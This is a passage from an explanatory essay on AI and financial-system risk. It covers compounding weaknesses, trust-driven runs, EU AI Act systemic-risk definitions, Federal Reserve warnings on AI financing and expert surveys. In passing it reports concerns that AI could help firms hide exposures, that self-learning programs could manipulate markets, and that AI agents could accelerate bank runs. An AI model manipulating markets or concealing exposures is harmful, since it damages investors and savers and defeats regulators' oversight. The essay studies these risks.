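| Common exposure | Many firms can lose money from the same event | Firms that use the same model take similar positions |
| Interconnectedness | One firm's default hurts its lenders, and then theirs | A few AI providers become hubs for the whole system |
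| Lack of substitutes | Few suppliers offer a vital service | A bank cannot quickly replace a failed AI provider |
| Leverage | Investors who borrowed have to sell when prices fall | AI speeds up their sales |

They then list eleven features of current AI that could make these weaknesses worse. AI is hard to monitor, few companies provide it, and many firms use similar models. People trust it too much. It is fast, it can help people conceal what they are doing, and criminals can use it. It produces false statements, depends on past data and is difficult to explain, and its legal status is unsettled.

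Difficulty of monitoring comes first because it is the only feature that contributes to all five weaknesses. Developers may not fully understand their own systems, users may not be able to tell whether an agent is doing what they intended, and authorities may not be able to check whether it follows the rules. If nobody can see a fault, every other problem has longer to grow. This resembles Bales's argument that some harms make a society less able to respond to all the others, and it supports the emphasis on oversight in steps 2 and 3.

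But the ranking is based on how many weaknesses a feature affects, not how much damage it does. Cecchetti and colleagues say this when explaining their table, and add that a feature affecting two weaknesses could be more dangerous than one affecting four. Yet their executive summary presents the features "in order of importance". According to a footnote, NotebookLM, an AI tool from Google, drafted the summary, and Cecchetti and colleagues then edited it extensively. The mismatch could have come from the tool or from their edits.

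The ranking also depends on how one divides the features. "Complexity makes AIs inscrutable" ranks last and affects only one weakness, although Cecchetti and colleagues blame complexity for the monitoring problem that ranks first. Merging the two features would move inscrutability from the bottom of the list to the top.

The table compares features with weaknesses but not with each other, which is the more important limitation for the compounding argument. Eleven features make 55 pairs, and the text discusses only a few of them, such as excessive trust hindering oversight. One historical example does combine several problems. Before 2008, the insurer AIG built up connections throughout the financial system, but even the firms that dealt with it could not see most of its exposures. When AIG got into difficulty, they all hurried to close their positions. Cecchetti and colleagues think AI could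 help firms hide exposures in a similar way.

Experts and official bodies do not attribute all of the risk to AI. Risk managers already learn the same theories from the same textbooks, and four suppliers have over half the market for financial risk-management systems. Flash crashes have so far done limited damage. AI may also help firms to spot risks, and how dangerous it becomes will depend on how companies and societies choose to use it.

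### How trust can turn into a run

According to Cecchetti and colleagues, people are sceptical of algorithms at first, but once they come to trust them, they tend to do so blindly and check less, even as the decisions get more complicated. People are also less forgiving of mistakes by an algorithm than by a person.

People can only lose trust over errors they know about, and few of the doctors in Schlicker's experiment noticed that their AI system had become less reliable. Their behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the last point. People may keep trusting a system through a long series of unnoticed mistakes and then abruptly lose that trust when somebody points the mistakes out.

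Abandoning a bad product usually reduces the disturbance it causes. But if hundreds of investment funds discover on the same morning that their shared model is wrong, they may all try to sell the assets it recommended, and there may be too few buyers. Each fund is responding sensibly to the news, yet together they make the disturbance larger. Whether distrust helps or harms therefore depends partly on how many people must abandon a product at the same time and whether they have an alternative.

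That is a more specific version of step 4 than a general decline in trust, and it is more plausible in finance because bank runs have happened many times. But it doesn't fully establish step 5, because a run can ruin a bank without making the public worse at correcting AI systems afterwards.

### Remedies that regulators already know

Financial authorities already have tools for limiting runs and cascades. They can make banks hold more capital, cap borrowing, halt trading or lend to solvent firms that are short of cash. Cecchetti and colleagues conclude, with some qualifications, that such tools are enough for AI. They would adjust them, for instance by raising capital and liquidity requirements, improving circuit breakers and changing the rules on market abuse. They also want AI providers and users to bear an appropriate share of the risk, and supervisors to have more staff, better computers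 and closer cooperation across borders.

Most of these measures would limit the damage from a failure without requiring anyone to predict it, which is sensible if monitoring is the biggest problem. The details still matter. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, one kind of trading pause never started and a stop-loss made the crash worse.

Another proposal, to label financial products that use AI, may conflict with their own evidence on trust. They cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who knew advice came from an AI followed it too readily, even against their own interests. A label with only the words "uses AI" could therefore encourage the overreliance it is meant to prevent. A label showing how often the system had been wrong would probably be more useful.

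If regulators act early, they may slow useful inventions, but if they wait, they may lose the chance to control the risks. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend phasing in rules and revising them quickly. Regulators repaired stock-market rules within weeks of the 2010 crash, though they had a visible failure to work from.

### Systemic risk in European law

Financial authorities can supervise a bank that uses AI, but they have no power over the company that built the model. In the EU, that company falls under the AI Act, which defines systemic risk differently.

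The Act's definition mentions effects on the whole market and harm that spreads from one product to the next, but it ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A model can also be designated on other grounds, but these too concern the most advanced models.

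*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, which Kasirzadeh wrote with the legal scholars Philipp Hacker and Lilian Edwards, criticises this definition. Finance researchers have spent decades studying how the parts of a system interact, but the Act's definition rests on the properties of one part. A small model built into every hospital's software could fall below the threshold, while an enormous model that hardly anyone uses could exceed it. The definition is also poorly suited to cases where several ordinary models fail together, or where a model becomes dangerous because of the social network it runs on.

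The three prefer the EU's Digital Services Act in this respect. It applies its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and lists the kinds of harm they must assess, including harm to elections and fundamental rights. The number of users is a better guide than training effort to how many people a failure would affect. But the law also has critics, who say it never defines systemic risk and leaves regulators and platforms to argue about what counts.

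The best defence of the AI Act is that a regulator has to give orders to somebody, and no company owns the interaction between a hospital's software, a bank's chatbot and a network of fake accounts. The developer of an advanced model is easy to identify. It can estimate how much computation training will take before release, when it is still possible to prevent harm, but nobody knows how many people will use the model until after release. Some dangers also depend on capability alone, since a model that could help one person make a biological weapon would be dangerous even with far fewer than 45 million users.

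Bank regulation offers a partial precedent. Authorities require extra capital from individual banks whose failure would hurt many others, which justifies placing duties on single AI companies to control risk across the system. But authorities choose those banks largely for their size and connections rather than the skill of their traders, so the precedent gives much less support to using an AI model's capability as the main test. A regulator could assess a model's capability before release and also consider how widely it is used afterwards.

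Bengio and colleagues' International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the term differently. It separates misuse and malfunctions from systemic risks, which cover AI's effects on jobs and human autonomy. Listing these risks separately helps readers find the evidence on each, but it doesn't show whether losing jobs would make people more vulnerable to manipulation.

### The Federal Reserve and the money behind AI

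The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also considers how risks interact. Its *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* warns that an attack on an important supplier could affect many institutions, and would do more harm if they had few alternatives. In *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, stresses AI's role in cybersecurity and risk management, where it could reduce risk.

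The Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report discusses at length how AI is financed. The figures here come from *聯儲局調查*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. Companies issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in the year to October, about five times the total for 2023. Debts, guarantees and leases that have not yet begun may together exceed $3 trillion. If AI companies' profits disappoint, share prices could fall, lenders could become more cautious, and companies could invest less, which would slow the economy. Hedge funds have borrowed more than at any time since the data began in 2013, so they might have to sell as prices fell.

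The institution best placed to see the debts is describing a feedback loop, but a different one from the loop in the five steps. It could happen even if nobody missed an error or believed a fake and every AI system involved worked perfectly. It could even start because people hand over less work to AI than investors expected. In their introduction 11 months earlier, Cecchetti and colleagues mentioned the high valuations of AI companies only in a footnote.

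In his speech *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), Fed board member Michael Barr discussed dangers closer to the five steps. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports his concern that traders who rely on AI models could move as a herd, and that self-learning programs could manipulate markets. He also warned that AI agents might move deposits faster than banks could respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

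The last of these warnings fits with Cecchetti and colleagues' remark that a viral deepfake could cause a bank run. Suppose a bank can pay out 20 percent of its deposits at once, and a fake video convinces customers that it is about to fail. If they withdraw 1 percent an hour, the bank has 20 hours to refute the video and borrow from the central bank, but if their AI agents withdraw 10 percent an hour, it has only two hours. Synthetic media and automation would each make the other more dangerous, as the compounding argument predicts.

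Deposit insurance would weaken this effect, since customers with insured deposits have little reason to withdraw them. The bank could also slow withdrawals while it checked that each agent had its customer's permission, though Barr thinks banks may find this check hard to do. But customers who cannot get their money may take the delay as proof that the video was right.

### What the polls asked

The Fed's staff also ask market participants which risks they consider most salient. In autumn 2025, 30 percent named AI, according to WICPA's *Fed survey*. International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) reports that 87 percent did in autumn 2026. 4Nieuws' *AI en financiële stabiliteit* (2026) converted the 2026 percentages into numbers of people.

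| Risk named | Spring 2026 (20 people) | Autumn 2026 (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 20 |
| Fall in the price of risky assets | 7 | 12 |
| Higher long-term interest rates | 4 | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 4 | 10 |
| US government debt | 6 | 10 |

One respondent changing their answer would move the autumn result by more than 4 percentage points. Respondents also named more of these five risks overall, about 2.7 each in autumn compared with 1.6 in spring, so part of AI's rise may reflect a gloomier mood. "AI" covered several worries, including high share prices, cyberattacks and complicated financing. The risk people mention most need not be the worst. 樊 (2026) notes in *美联储重磅报告*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that respondents expected the gravest consequences from cyberattacks and government debt.

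A poll by the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of finance experts whether investment in AI puts the wider economy at risk, and whether the way money flows within the industry compounds that risk. The second question concerns arrangements such as a chipmaker lending to the companies that buy its chips. If those customers fail, the chipmaker loses both its loans and future sales to them.

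Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* prints three comments on this second question, which illustrate the disagreement but don't show how the whole panel divided. Darrell Duffie of Stanford agreed that the feedback makes the industry more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT disagreed, arguing that lending within the industry keeps the risk away from banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey of Duke was uncertain. He recalled telecom suppliers that financed their customers in 1999, but thought Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, lends little compared with what it earns.

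Duffie and Parker could both be right. A chipmaker that earns $100 billion a year and has lent $10 billion can absorb the loss without passing it on. If it has lent $150 billion, mostly with borrowed money, its own lenders may also lose money. The Fed similarly thinks that circular financing could either contain losses or hide how large they might become.

Other surveys mention links between risks without measuring them. NABE's *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) covers 151 American business economists. Its co-chair, Selma Hepp, said it showed growing recognition that the economy's problems are "increasingly interconnected", but she was interpreting answers on many subjects. In the World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026), AI was the leading source of optimism, although respondents also worried about falling asset prices.

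Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that American macroeconomists most often expect the next recession in 2029 or later, and that the most likely cause is a collapse in AI spending. It adds that such a collapse may be hard to separate from a stock-market crash, since technology companies make up a third to a half of the S&P 500. If so, a survey that lists the two as separate causes would be describing the same event twice.

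### What an expert survey can show

Expert opinion about AI and markets has changed quickly. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) describes how investors first feared that AI would not work well enough to repay its costs. Early in 2026 they feared it worked so well that it would destroy software companies. By September they were worried about high share prices and circular financing. Each fear may have been reasonable at the time, but a survey at any one point would have given a misleading impression of a settled view.

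Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they read the same news and talk to one another. The formula for checkers who make similar mistakes gives a rough estimate of this effect. If the errors of the Fed's 23 respondents had a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3, which Spiro considers typical for human forecasters, their answers would provide only about as much evidence as three to seven independent opinions.

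Asking experts about each risk separately cannot show whether they think the risks compound. Suppose an economist sees a 10 percent chance of a major AI-assisted attack on a payment system next year, and a 10 percent chance of a stock-market crash. If she thinks the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 percent. If she thinks an attack would raise the chance of a crash to 40 percent, the chance of both is 4 percent. She would answer the two separate questions the same way in either case. Researchers would also have to ask whether the damage from the two would compound, how likely a crash is after an attack, and why, since a third event might cause both.

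Nobody has a track record of predicting AI disasters that spread through whole societies, so there is no way to tell which experts deserve the most weight. METR's reviewers could at least examine Anthropic's evidence before judging its claims. Experts could build a track record by answering smaller questions about how one problem leads to another, such as how many banks will report disruption within a week if a large AI provider goes offline for a day, or how much trading will fall after the next false report that moves the market. Some of these events will probably happen within a few years, and researchers could then compare the answers with what happened.
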